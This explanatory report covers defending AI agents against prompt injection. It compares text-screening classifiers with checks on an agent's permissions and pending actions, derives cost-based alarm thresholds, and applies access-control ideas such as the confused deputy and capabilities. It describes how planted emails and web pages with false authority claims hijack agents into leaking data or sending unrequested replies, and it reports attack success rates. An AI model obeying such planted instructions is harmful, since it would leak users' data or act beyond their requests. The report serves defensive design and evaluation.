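# Should detection of manipulation depend on what an AI agent can do?

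## What is being detected, and the two ways to detect it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over several steps. The tools may let it search the web, open files, run commands, send email or pay a bill. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, and some of them write text to make the agent do something its user never asked for. Developers defend against this in two broad ways. They can screen incoming text for signs of manipulation, using the same test for every agent, or they can check what the particular agent has permission to do, what its user wanted and what it is about to do. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same email, and they fail in different ways.

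### How an agent works, and why it can be misled

A language model on its own only produces text. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent. The developer's application sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. If the model needs a tool, it replies with a tool call, which gives the tool's name and the details to fill in, such as a recipient and a message. The application runs the tool and sends back the result, called the tool output. The model reads that along with everything that came before, and either proposes another call or finishes. The model, in Anthropic's words, "never runs anything on its own", so ordinary software can refuse a pending call before it runs. The developer does not always control this step, because some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's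 servers, and the developer usually sees those calls only after they have finished.

An AI agent is vulnerable to manipulation because the developer's rules, the user's request and a web page by an unknown author all reach the model as one stream of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). Attackers used to type database commands into web forms and get the database to run them. Parameterised queries solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before the database looks at what the visitor typed. He explains that a language model has no place for such a fix, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far and nothing in that process separates instructions from data.

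Developers label each part of the model's input as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds, even when the label contradicts it. A small study, *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026), tried presenting untrusted text to the model as if a tool had returned it. This showed no sign of helping and often made matters worse.

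*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measures how well models distinguish instructions from the text they are asked to process. The researchers added an unrelated question, such as what a group of crows is called, to ordinary tasks, such as deciding whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative. They tested each question both among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and inside the passage, where the model should treat it as part of the text. The score is the share of questions the model left unanswered in the passage, out of those it answered among the instructions. No model scored high on the set of 9,160 cases. Rewording the prompt or retraining the model either changed little or made the model less useful.

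Those were the models of 2024, and there has been progress since. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, note that the strongest recent models are getting better at telling planted instructions from harmless content. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a change to the model's architecture that represents data tokens differently from instruction tokens. The change improved the separation of instructions from data in several model families and made attacks succeed less often, though the work covers only single exchanges and an agent's loop has many. So the claim that models have no reliable boundary between instructions and data means that the separation isn't guaranteed. A model may resist nearly every attack, but its developer still can't be sure it will resist the next one.

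### What counts as manipulation

In this report, manipulation of an agent means deliberately using text to make the agent act outside what its user asked for or its developer allows. It is most commonly called prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants them in material the agent will read while working for somebody else, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on real products, including the GPT-4 version of Bing's chatbot. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, stresses that a third party carries out the indirect attack and that the user is often the victim. NIST also uses the narrower term "agent hijacking" for cases where planted text leads an agent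 to take harmful actions.

A planted instruction can do more than cause a single bad reply. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that such an instruction can change which tool the agent picks, the details it fills in, or how it interprets the results of earlier calls.

Social engineering is manipulation by a plausible story. Con artists have long used it on people, such as by claiming to call from the bank or that the boss has already approved the transfer. Direct and indirect injection differ in how the text reaches the agent, whereas social engineering is defined by what the text contains, so an email can be both an indirect injection and social engineering. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks have moved toward social engineering and away from blunt orders to ignore previous instructions.

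### Two questions that "detection" runs together

Suppose a company receives an email from an outside address. The sender asks for this month's payroll file to be sent to the company's auditor at that same address. Three AI agents read the email, each for a different employee.

- Agent A can only summarise messages for its user.
- Agent B can also send mail, but only to people inside the company.
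- Agent C can read the payroll records and send mail to anyone.

Whether somebody wrote this email to manipulate an agent has the same answer for all three agents, because they have the same email. Whether it would do harm if it worked depends on the agent. Agent C could hand over everyone's salary details in two tool calls. Agent B cannot open the file or write to the outsider, but it could pass the request to a payroll clerk, who might trust it more because it came from a colleague's address. Agent A can at worst produce a summary that makes the request sound routine, and then a person has to decide what to do. Security engineers call the place where an outsider can influence a system a source, and the action through which that influence does damage a sink. All three agents have the source, but only C has the sink that the attacker wants.

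The email may be honest, since auditors do ask for payroll records. If the company has hired this firm and C's user has told C to send the auditors whatever they need, refusing would be a mistake.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example, in which a document contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is content to report if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate instruction if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The paper sorts prompt injections along nine properties and lists what a person must know to judge each one. Three can be judged from the attack's wording alone: whether it comes in one piece or several, whether a reviewer could understand it without decoding, and whether it waits for some condition. Three more require knowing the user's task, such as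 whether the attack concerns the same subject as the task. The remaining three require facts about the system, such as which senders it trusts. Judging whether an attack aims to change the agent's choice of actions also requires the list of available actions. This argument covers what information a judgement requires, but doesn't establish whether a detector given the extra information would use it well.

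Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested the point with 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in only one clause. In one version the sender claimed authority, for example by saying that company policy had already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements. In the other the sender merely remarked that an automatic reply would be fine. The test was whether two versions of Prompt Guard, a Meta classifier that takes only the text as input, could tell the emails apart. The measure was the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random email with the claim than to a random one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.43 to 0.59. This is a hard test for Prompt Guard, since none of the emails contained the "ignore all instructions" vocabulary that such classifiers are trained to detect.

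In the other half of the experiment, whether the agent should reply depended on the user's request, not on the clause. The agent should have replied to both versions of an email if the user had asked it to confirm receipt, and to neither if the user had asked only for a summary. When asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of those without it. A perfect detector of false authority would therefore have left most of these unrequested replies in place.

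Harm without a manipulator also occurs outside constructed pairs of this kind. Zverev and colleagues show an email assistant that has been told to summarise messages and ignore any requests in them. It receives a friendly note about a team-building event from Daniel, who asks for a prompt confirmation, and the assistant sends one despite its instructions. Daniel is not attacking anyone, so a screen for manipulation would be right to let his note through.

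Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use cases where a message claims approval to argue informally that any fixed policy either lets some attacks through or blocks some honest requests. Their reason is that an attacker can always supply a false statement that would make the requested action proper if it were true. The argument assumes that the agent has no evidence beyond what it has read, which can fail in cases like the payroll email. A company that keeps the auditor's address on file can compare it with the one in the email, and the attacker can't change that record by writing a more persuasive message.

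*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) calls injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem". That description fits Agent C well but Agent A badly, because a misleading summary is a problem of content and A has no tool to withhold.

### Screening the text and judging the action

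Context-free screening means scoring incoming text for manipulation without information about the agent's task, permissions or next action. Typically a classifier scores each text, and the system removes the text or raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold set by the developer. The payroll email gets the same score whether it goes to A, B or C. One filter can therefore serve every agent a company runs, and it acts before the model reads the text. But such filters often lack the context needed to recognise a lie, which is OpenAI's objection to relying on them.

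Action-conditioned assessment means judging risk from what the agent may do, what its user asked it to do and what it is about to do. A system can use any of these without the others.

Standing permissions are the rules and credentials the agent holds before it reads anything. David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that rule, Agent C would lose its access to payroll while it handled a stranger's email, whether or not the stranger was honest. This works without detecting manipulation, but it also means Agent C couldn't use payroll to help with a real auditor's emailed request.

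Liu and colleagues point out that most filters decide from the untrusted text alone, and they built one that also uses the user's request. It converts the request and the document into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, then does so again with one sentence left out. The difference between the two lists represents what that sentence adds in context. A classifier uses this difference and the sentence's own meaning to estimate the likelihood, from 0 to 1, that the sentence is malicious. The system deletes sentences that score above a threshold before the agent sees the document. Like a context-free screen, this detector works on text, but the user's request gives it some context. It doesn't take permissions into account, so it would treat A and C alike if their users had made the same request.

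The pending action is the most specific of the three. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a system that examines an agent's decision before a step runs and either releases or blocks it. Formally, the agent's next action depends on the user's request and everything the agent has read so far. An attack succeeds if tampering with what the agent reads leads to an action that is not equivalent, for the purposes of the task, to the one it would otherwise have taken. In a live system, only the actual action can be observed, so the checker has to infer what an untampered agent would have done. The details of the call matter as much as its type. Chang and colleagues note that a payment the user expects can still go to the wrong account, and an email to "the auditor" is safe only if the address is correct.

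OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* similarly advises ordinary users to give an agent access only to the data it needs, to give it specific tasks, and to review an action before confirming it.

These checks belong at different points in the loop:

| Point in the loop | Check | What the check has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Setting its permissions | The tools and credentials it will hold |
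| After a tool returns text, before the model reads it | Context-free screening | The text alone |
| The same point | Task-aware screening | The text and the user's request |
| After the model proposes a call, before the call runs | Assessment of the pending action | The call and its details, plus the request, the permissions and what the agent has read, if the developer supplies them |

The last row covers very different kinds of checker. One is another language model that weighs the circumstances. The other is a fixed rule in ordinary software, which is closer to what access-control theory calls a reference monitor. Either kind can miss harm that involves no suspicious tool call. Chang and colleagues describe an injected instruction to report a $500 invoice as a $50 one, so the user gets the summary they asked for, but with the wrong figure.

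### How to count the errors

Three rates recur in the evidence. The true-positive rate is the share of manipulated inputs, or of dangerous actions, that a detector catches. If it flags 45 of 50 manipulated emails, its true-positive rate is 90%, and the remaining 10% is its miss rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs or actions that it flags by mistake. If it flags 20 of 1,000 harmless emails, its false-positive rate is 2%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. If that happens in 10 of 200 attempts, the rate is 5%.

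These figures can't be converted into one another, because a text screen counts emails and pages while a check on pending actions counts tool calls, and a single email may lead to six calls or none. The attack success rate depends on what the agent can do as well as on the detector. For theft of the payroll file by email, Agent A's rate is zero even with every detector switched off, because A can neither open the file nor send it.

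The attack success rate also depends on the user's request and on how many attempts the attacker gets. OpenAI reports a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that worked 50% of the time in testing with one particular user prompt, which asked for deep research on a day's emails. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which attackers adapted their injections against Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, as it worked on code. The attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

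## What the costs of errors imply for detection thresholds

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but interrupts more honest work. Statisticians make such choices by comparing the harm from a missed attack with the harm from a false alarm. A missed attack is worse when the agent can do more damage, so the same email could warrant an alarm for one agent and not for another, even if it is equally suspicious for both.

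### When a flag is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a text is manipulative, s the chance that the manipulation succeeds if the agent reads the text, H the harm the agent could then do, and C the cost of a false alarm (which has nothing to do with Agent C). If the system passes the text, harm follows only when the text is manipulative and the manipulation works, so passing costs p·s·H on average. If the system flags the text, the cost arises only when the text was harmless, so flagging costs (1 − p)·C on average. Flagging is cheaper when

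p·s·H > (1 − p)·C.

Adding p·C to both sides and dividing by C + s·H turns this into a threshold. The system should flag the text when

p > C / (C + s·H).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general form, in which each combination of verdict and truth has its own cost. A bank can therefore be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The short formula assumes that a flag averts all the harm. If it averts only half, the s·H term is halved and the threshold rises. The formula also assumes that a correct flag has no downside, but a reviewer may spend time on it, or the user may lose a useful web page because of one planted sentence. If these losses total K, the threshold becomes C / (C + s·H − K), and once K exceeds s·H there is no reason to flag anything.

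C, the harm done by a false alarm, depends on what happens after a flag. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, 2026) considers systems that drop the flagged tool output or stop to ask a human, and treats the user's task as lost either way. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes layered systems in which the first filter only sends suspicious outputs to a slower check, without blocking them. A false alarm in such a system adds about a second of processing, which justifies a much lower threshold.

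We can apply the rule to the three agents that received the payroll email, using invented figures. A needless interruption does 1 unit of harm, so C = 1, and s is 0.5 for all three agents. Agent A's misleading summary does 2 units of harm, Agent B's message to the payroll clerk does 20, and Agent C's leak of everyone's salary does 20,000.

| Agent | H | Threshold | If p = 0.05 | If p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
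| A (summarises) | 2 | 0.5 | Pass | Pass |
| B (mails colleagues) | 20 | about 0.09 | Pass | Flag |
| C (reads payroll, mails anyone) | 20,000 | about 0.0001 | Flag | Flag |

A false alarm may also cost more when the agent is powerful, because powerful agents tend to do more valuable work. If C and H both grow tenfold, the threshold stays the same. In this example, though, a false alarm would have to cost 10,000 units to raise Agent C's threshold to Agent A's.

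The value of s matters as much as H because the formula uses only their product. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026) quotes Google's threat researchers, who found web pages with commands to delete every file on the machine of anyone using an AI assistant. The researchers judged the commands potentially devastating but unlikely to work. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measured something close to s for injections found on real websites. Across 13 models asked to summarise pages, compliance with the injections peaked at 8% when the models received plain text and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when they received the page's structure. If s were 0.01, Agent C's threshold would rise to about 0.005. But these were mostly crude injections, and an attacker who can keep trying succeeds much more often,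 as the tests of repeated attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 showed.

### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows that when attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce a large share of false alarms. The paper is about software that watches computers for break-ins, but Axelsson began with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only a 1% chance of having it, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive. He then imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on just 1 harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. He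 cited research on industrial plants suggesting that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose 1 in 1,000 tool outputs contains an injection, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 69.4% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the rates Liu measured for one version of Prompt Guard 2 on an agent benchmark. In a million outputs, the detector catches 694 of the 1,000 injections and flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless outputs. About 6.5% of its 10,684 alarms are therefore correct.

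Such an alarm still raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 6.5%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.03%. For Agents A and B, 6.5% is below the threshold for a flag, so the system should ignore the alarm. For Agent C, even 0.03% is above the threshold, so the system should flag every output, with or without an alarm. With these invented costs, the detector doesn't change what any of the three systems should do, but it would for an agent whose H was between about 29 and 6,460.

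Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, found the same pattern for network alarms. In their example, a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. Following the detector is the best policy only when between about 7 in 100 million and about 7 in 1,000 attempts to use the system are intrusions. Below that range, the best policy is to ignore every alarm, and above it, to treat every attempt as an intrusion.

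A detector that reports a score gives developers more options than one that only answers yes or no. Agent B's developer could require a higher score for an alarm, making alarms rarer and more often right. Agent C's developer could require a lower one, but would then need to find texts for which the detector can bring the chance of manipulation below 1 in 10,000. If it can't, flagging everything amounts to not letting Agent C read strangers' email while it has access to payroll. That is a change of permissions, like the one David C recommends, and it reduces H for every text. Making the model harder to fool also helps. At s = 0.01, Agent C's threshold of 0.5% falls between 0.03% and 6.5%, so the detector becomes worth following.

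The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases, checked the matches, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. At that rate, about 1 in 1,800 of the same detector's alarms would be right. The search could only find injections worded like ones already known, so the true rate is probably higher. To estimate how many second checks a filter would trigger, Kale and Vishwanath assume that 1% of tool outputs are attacks. At that rate, 41% of the detector's alarms would be right. The developer of Agent C would need a rate measured in a company's inbox, which none of these sources provides.

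False alarms also accumulate over a task. If an agent reads 20 harmless outputs and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. This assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. A detector that misreads the format of one tool's output may flag it every time, which would interrupt every task that uses that tool but fewer tasks overall.

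### Should permissions also change the estimate of p?

So far, permissions have affected only H, and therefore the threshold. A different claim is that permissions should also affect p, making the payroll email more likely to be an attack because Agent C received it. Both claims lead to more alarms for powerful agents, but they need different evidence.

The second claim is wrong for a single text, because the sender's purpose is the same whichever agent opens the email. All three copies should therefore get the same p.

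However, attackers can choose their targets. If they know or guess which agents can reach payroll, they will send more attacks to those agents. An email to Agent C from an unknown sender is then more likely to be an attack, so what the agent can do is evidence about who writes to it. If 1 in 100 of Agent C's emails were attacks instead of 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the same detector would be right 41% of the time instead of 6.5%.

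How much attackers aim in this way is an empirical question, and there is little sign of it on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they collected, and that many came from site owners trying to protect their content or identify bots. But someone who writes a web page usually can't know which agents will read it, whereas someone who sends an email picks the recipient. A developer could find out how much attackers target a particular agent by counting the confirmed attacks it receives. Without such a count, raising p merely because the agent is powerful would be a mistake, because H already reflects its power.

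Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a probability when the base rate changes but the characteristics of attacks and of harmless texts do not. Suppose a score of 0.9 is accurate on a test set in which half the texts are attacks. In traffic where 1 text in 1,000 is an attack, the adjusted probability is only about 0.009. Agent B's system should let that text through, and Agent C's should flag it.

Keeping p separate from the costs also preserves the practical advantage of context-free screening, because one score can serve every agent even if each has its own threshold. Elkan recommends training a classifier to estimate probabilities, then working out the best decision from those estimates and the costs. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) similarly separates how well a detector ranks texts from the decision to allow or block them. A filter that returns only "safe" or "unsafe"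 doesn't carry over between agents, because its supplier has already chosen the threshold.

A more serious difficulty is that detector scores are often poor estimates of probability, and a threshold of 0.0001 means little when applied to such scores. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on 47,611 texts in *From Detection to Decision*. The attacks that the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 missed at its default threshold had an average score of 0.0107, which amounts to rating them about 99% likely to be harmless. Rescaling the scores made them less extreme but recovered none of the missed attacks at that threshold. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, reports that three detectors from two vendors missed most injections meant to hijack a model's behaviour, and scored each missed injection as almost certainly harmless.

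If a detector ranks texts well but its scores are too extreme, Elkan recommends finding by experiment which score corresponds to the desired probability. This requires labelled examples from the agent's own traffic, which will contain few attacks to learn from when attacks are rare.

Instead of passing or blocking a doubtful text, the system can send it to a reviewer. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with costs of 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review. If the reviewer never made mistakes, the system should pass texts with p below 0.005, block those above 0.5 and send the rest for review. Their actual reviewer was a language model, GPT-5.5. With its threshold set to avoid misses, it rejected 98.6% of the harmless texts used to tune it. Using such a reviewer is close to blocking every text sent for review, but with the added cost of reviewing them.

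### Putting a figure on harm

Weighing stakes in permission decisions predates AI agents. *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007), from IBM and the US Department of Defense, proposed it for people who handle classified or commercially sensitive information. Conventional systems compared a person's clearance with a document's label, then granted or refused access. Organisations made exceptions outside the system to get work done, and nobody kept track of the total risk. The paper instead defined the risk of each request as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of that damage. The system grants requests below a "soft boundary" and refuses those above a "hard boundary". In between, it grants the request with precautions, such as extra auditing or a sandbox, and counts the excess risk against the person's risk budget. This approach is now called risk-adaptive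 access control.

In their model, a more valuable document also has a higher probability of causing damage, because people are more tempted to leak it. That makes sense for a person who sees the document and then decides whether to leak it. For an email to an agent, the comparable temptation comes earlier, when an attacker decides whom to write to, so it belongs in the base rate.

Nobody knows H exactly, but an estimate to within an order of magnitude is often precise enough. Cheng and colleagues took their values from existing sensitivity labels, each of which roughly corresponds to an order of magnitude of loss. If the estimate for Agent C is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, its threshold lies between about 0.00001 and 0.001, and an email with p = 0.2 should be flagged either way. For Agent B, the same error would move the threshold to between 0.01 and 0.5, which could change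 the decision about that email. Ulvila and Gaffney suggest estimating costs by working through the steps of responding to an alarm and repairing the damage, with industry surveys as a rough guide. A developer who ignores H and uses a threshold of 0.5 on accurate probabilities for every agent is still assuming that letting an attack through costs no more, on average, than a false alarm.

An agent's permissions can also change after it has read a text. Agent A might let through a suspicious email today, keep a summary of it, and gain access to payroll next month. *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity* (Clark, Tapiador and colleagues, 2010) extended the earlier model to labels that are uncertain or change over time. The system could store p with the text and anything derived from it, then compare p with a new threshold whenever the permissions change or another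 agent receives the material. This works only if the system tracks where its information came from.

Harm can be delayed even when permissions stay the same. For example, an agent may save a planted instruction to memory and act on it in a later session. The estimate of H for saving a note should therefore include what any future reader of the note could do. Applied strictly, this rule would make much ordinary note-taking look dangerous, so the developer has to choose between more interruptions and a later check, when an agent acts on the note. Precautions can also come too late. According to the abstract of *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences*, malicious users may do damage before any mitigating step takes effect. Auditing Agent C's outgoing mail the next morning would reveal the leak but not recover the salary file.

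### Grading harm by the call

When a text arrives, H has to include the harm from everything the agent might do after reading it. Once the agent has proposed a call, the system can assess that call alone. The factor s drops out because, if the call serves an attacker, the manipulation has already worked. The rule becomes p > C / (C + H), where p is now the probability that the call serves an attacker and H is the harm of this one call. Agent C then no longer needs the same extreme threshold for every call. The system can allow a calendar search despite evidence of manipulation that would be enough to block an email containing the payroll file.

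The name of the tool is a poor guide to H, as Elkan's example of card payments shows. He supposes that approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. Both requests use the same tool and differ only in the amount.

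Most tool calls don't come with an estimate of the harm an error would do. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) describes StepGate, a system that decides when a small model should hand a step over to a larger one. StepGate grades tool calls by how easily someone could reverse the action and how far its effects reach.

| Tier | Kind of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reads without changing anything | Search the calendar |
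| R1 | Makes a small, reversible change | Draft an email without sending it |
| R2 | Has effects that outsiders can see, or that involve money or privacy | Email an outside address |
| R3 | Destroys something or is hard to reverse | Permanently delete a file |

The tier depends on both the call and its arguments. Deleting one message and deleting a whole mailbox may use the same tool, but the second removes much more. StepGate requires more confidence before it lets the small model carry out higher-tier actions.

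The payroll case shows two gaps in this scheme. First, the scheme would grade emailing the salary file to a stranger as R2, the same as emailing the lunch menu, even though nobody can take back a leaked file. The grade should also depend on how sensitive the data is, as it does in Cheng and colleagues' labels. Second, the scheme would grade opening a payroll record as R0 because that changes nothing, but the agent's next call could then leak the data. A system that grades each call without considering what the agent has already read will underrate the email that follows.

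There is little evidence yet that such tiers improve decisions. Younesi designed them for mistakes by small models, with no attacker involved. The study compared StepGate with a version that lacked the risk information. When both versions sent the same share of steps to the larger model, each completed 82.7% of tasks. The full version carried out wrong actions in tier R2 or above on 3.8% of steps, compared with 5.8% for the other, a difference of one step out of 52. Even when StepGate estimates a low chance of error, the application's own rules can still block the call or require a human to confirm it.

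## What access-control theory says about manipulated programs

Access control is the part of computer security that covers who may do what to which resource. It includes rules that can block a call regardless of the model's confidence. Engineers in this field dealt with manipulated programs long before language models existed. They found that an ordinary request can do damage because of the receiving program's rights, and they looked for ways to prevent this without judging the request's wording.

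### A compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes the standard example, which comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. The engineers wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler record them in a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, they let the compiler write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

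The company kept its billing records in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. One user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the right to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The user had no right to change BILL. The compiler had that right, but only because the engineers wanted it to write to STAT. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using for which file. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines a confused deputy as a deputy that somebody has manipulated into misusing its authority. But Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant any harm, and the company would have lost its records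 either way.

Hardy considered whether the compiler should have checked the file name. It couldn't require output to go to the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send it elsewhere. It couldn't refuse every name in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to that directory, and the directory had a different name when the code was written. Refusing only BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed, and the compiler would have needed an update whenever a new one appeared. Whether a file name was acceptable also depended on who supplied it.

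According to Hardy, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers gave the compiler its extra right. After that, the same request to the same code could destroy the company's records. A context-free screen would have given the request the same score before and after the change.

Agent C is in a similar position. The sender of the payroll email can't open the salary file but can ask C for it, and C's own credentials give it access. Unlike the name BILL, which contained no clue that anything was wrong, an email may contain a false claim of authority or an odd address. Screening emails may therefore still help, even though Hardy's story shows that inspecting a request can be insufficient.

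### Joining the name to the right

Tymshare's first repair was a new command that let the compiler choose whose authority to use. If the compiler chose the user's, an attempt to open BILL would fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and files weren't the only things that needed protection. The rules for opening a file were also becoming too complicated, and the last version Hardy wrote down contained 14 "ands" and "ors". Each new exception made some previously secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke some legitimate program.

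Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object named on it. (This sense of the word is unrelated to an AI system's skill.) The company gives the compiler a capability for STAT, which the compiler uses to write statistics. A user who wants debugging output supplies a capability for the file that should receive it, and the compiler uses that capability to write it. A user without permission to write to BILL can't supply a capability for it, so the attack fails even though nobody checks the file name.

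Tymshare's original arrangement is an example of what Miller and colleagues call ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks for a file by name, without presenting a credential, and the system grants or refuses the request. One party can therefore supply the file's name while another unintentionally supplies the right to open it. An agent that runs under an employee's account has ambient authority over everything the employee can access.

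Suppose instead that C started each task with only the capabilities its user attached to the request. To summarize the day's mail, C would get a capability to read the inbox. The email could still mention the payroll file, but C couldn't open it. For a real audit, the user could attach one capability for this month's payroll file and another for emailing the auditor's address on record. Miller and colleagues also explain how to make such access temporary. C would receive a capability for an intermediary that forwards C's requests to the file, and the user could turn off the intermediary when the task was over.

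Capabilities prevent confusion only if the program keeps track of what each one is for. Miller and colleagues warn that a person who tries every key until a door opens can still become a confused deputy. A compiler can avoid this because its programmers decide in advance which capability goes with which output. Agent C's choices come from a language model, and a stranger's email that the model has just read may change how it uses its capabilities. If C has one capability to read the payroll file and another to send mail to anyone, it can combine them to leak the salaries.

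Agents also usually refer to files and addresses by name. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a permission system for coding agents that draws on capabilities, but doesn't call it a true capability system. In this system, the model proposes a name as text, and software outside the model checks whether that agent may use it.

### Fewer rights, and a check on every use

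One of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, least privilege, is that every program should run with only the rights its job requires. Agent C needs neither the payroll file nor outgoing mail to summarise mail, so least privilege would give it only Agent A's access for that task. But when the user asks C to send payroll records to the auditors, the job requires both. Least privilege can then limit C to one file and one address, though it can't remove the dangerous combination.

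They also advise designers to refuse access by default and specify when to allow it, because mistakes are then easier to notice. A faulty rule for granting access tends to refuse a legitimate request, which somebody soon notices, while a faulty rule for denying access tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed. A context-free screen has this second weakness, since it passes whatever it doesn't flag as an attack. Refusing by default also has a drawback, because every legitimate request it blocks is a false alarm.

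Complete mediation means checking the authority for every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. That is difficult for Agent C because the mail server can verify that a call came from C's account, but it can't tell whether the user or the stranger prompted C to send the payroll file. Saltzer and Schroeder are also sceptical of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If C's user once clicked "always allow" for outgoing mail, the payroll email would go out under an approval meant for something else.

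The component that performs these checks is called a reference monitor. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described the concept for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. The monitor compares each attempt to use data, a program or a device with a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
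- The monitor runs every time, without exception.
- The monitor is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used these requirements to criticise GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check while the operating system was acting on the program's behalf. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify.

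A short program that checks each recipient of Agent C's emails against a list of approved addresses could meet all three requirements. A second language model that judges whether an email seems appropriate could not meet all three, because nobody can test such a model completely. But the program fails the second requirement if Agent C can send data out another way, such as through a tool that runs on the model provider's servers.

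Anderson wanted a design that people could verify because testing by attack proves little. Every known team of testers had broken into the systems it attacked, but Anderson argued that if a team had failed, this would have shown only that the system's security was unknown. Likewise, a low attack success rate against a text detector doesn't show that the detector is secure. A verified monitor guarantees only that the agent stays within its policy. If the policy lets C send payroll records to anyone, the monitor will allow C to leak them.

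### What an agent may do after reading a stranger's email

So far, C's permissions have depended on its user and its task, but they can also depend on what C has read. Narisetty and colleagues propose setting them this way with the Biba model, a set of rules from the 1970s for protecting data integrity, meaning freedom from improper changes. The model assigns an integrity level to every program and piece of data. A program that reads data below its own level drops to that level, and no program may modify anything above its level.

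This means an agent may not authorise a high-integrity action, such as a payment, once it has read untrusted text. Agent C would start at its user's level and drop to the stranger's level when it opened the payroll email. It could still write a summary, but it couldn't pay an invoice or email the payroll file without approval through a trusted channel, such as the user's confirmation. Like David C's advice to match a model's privileges to the author of the text, this rule doesn't require estimating how likely manipulation is.

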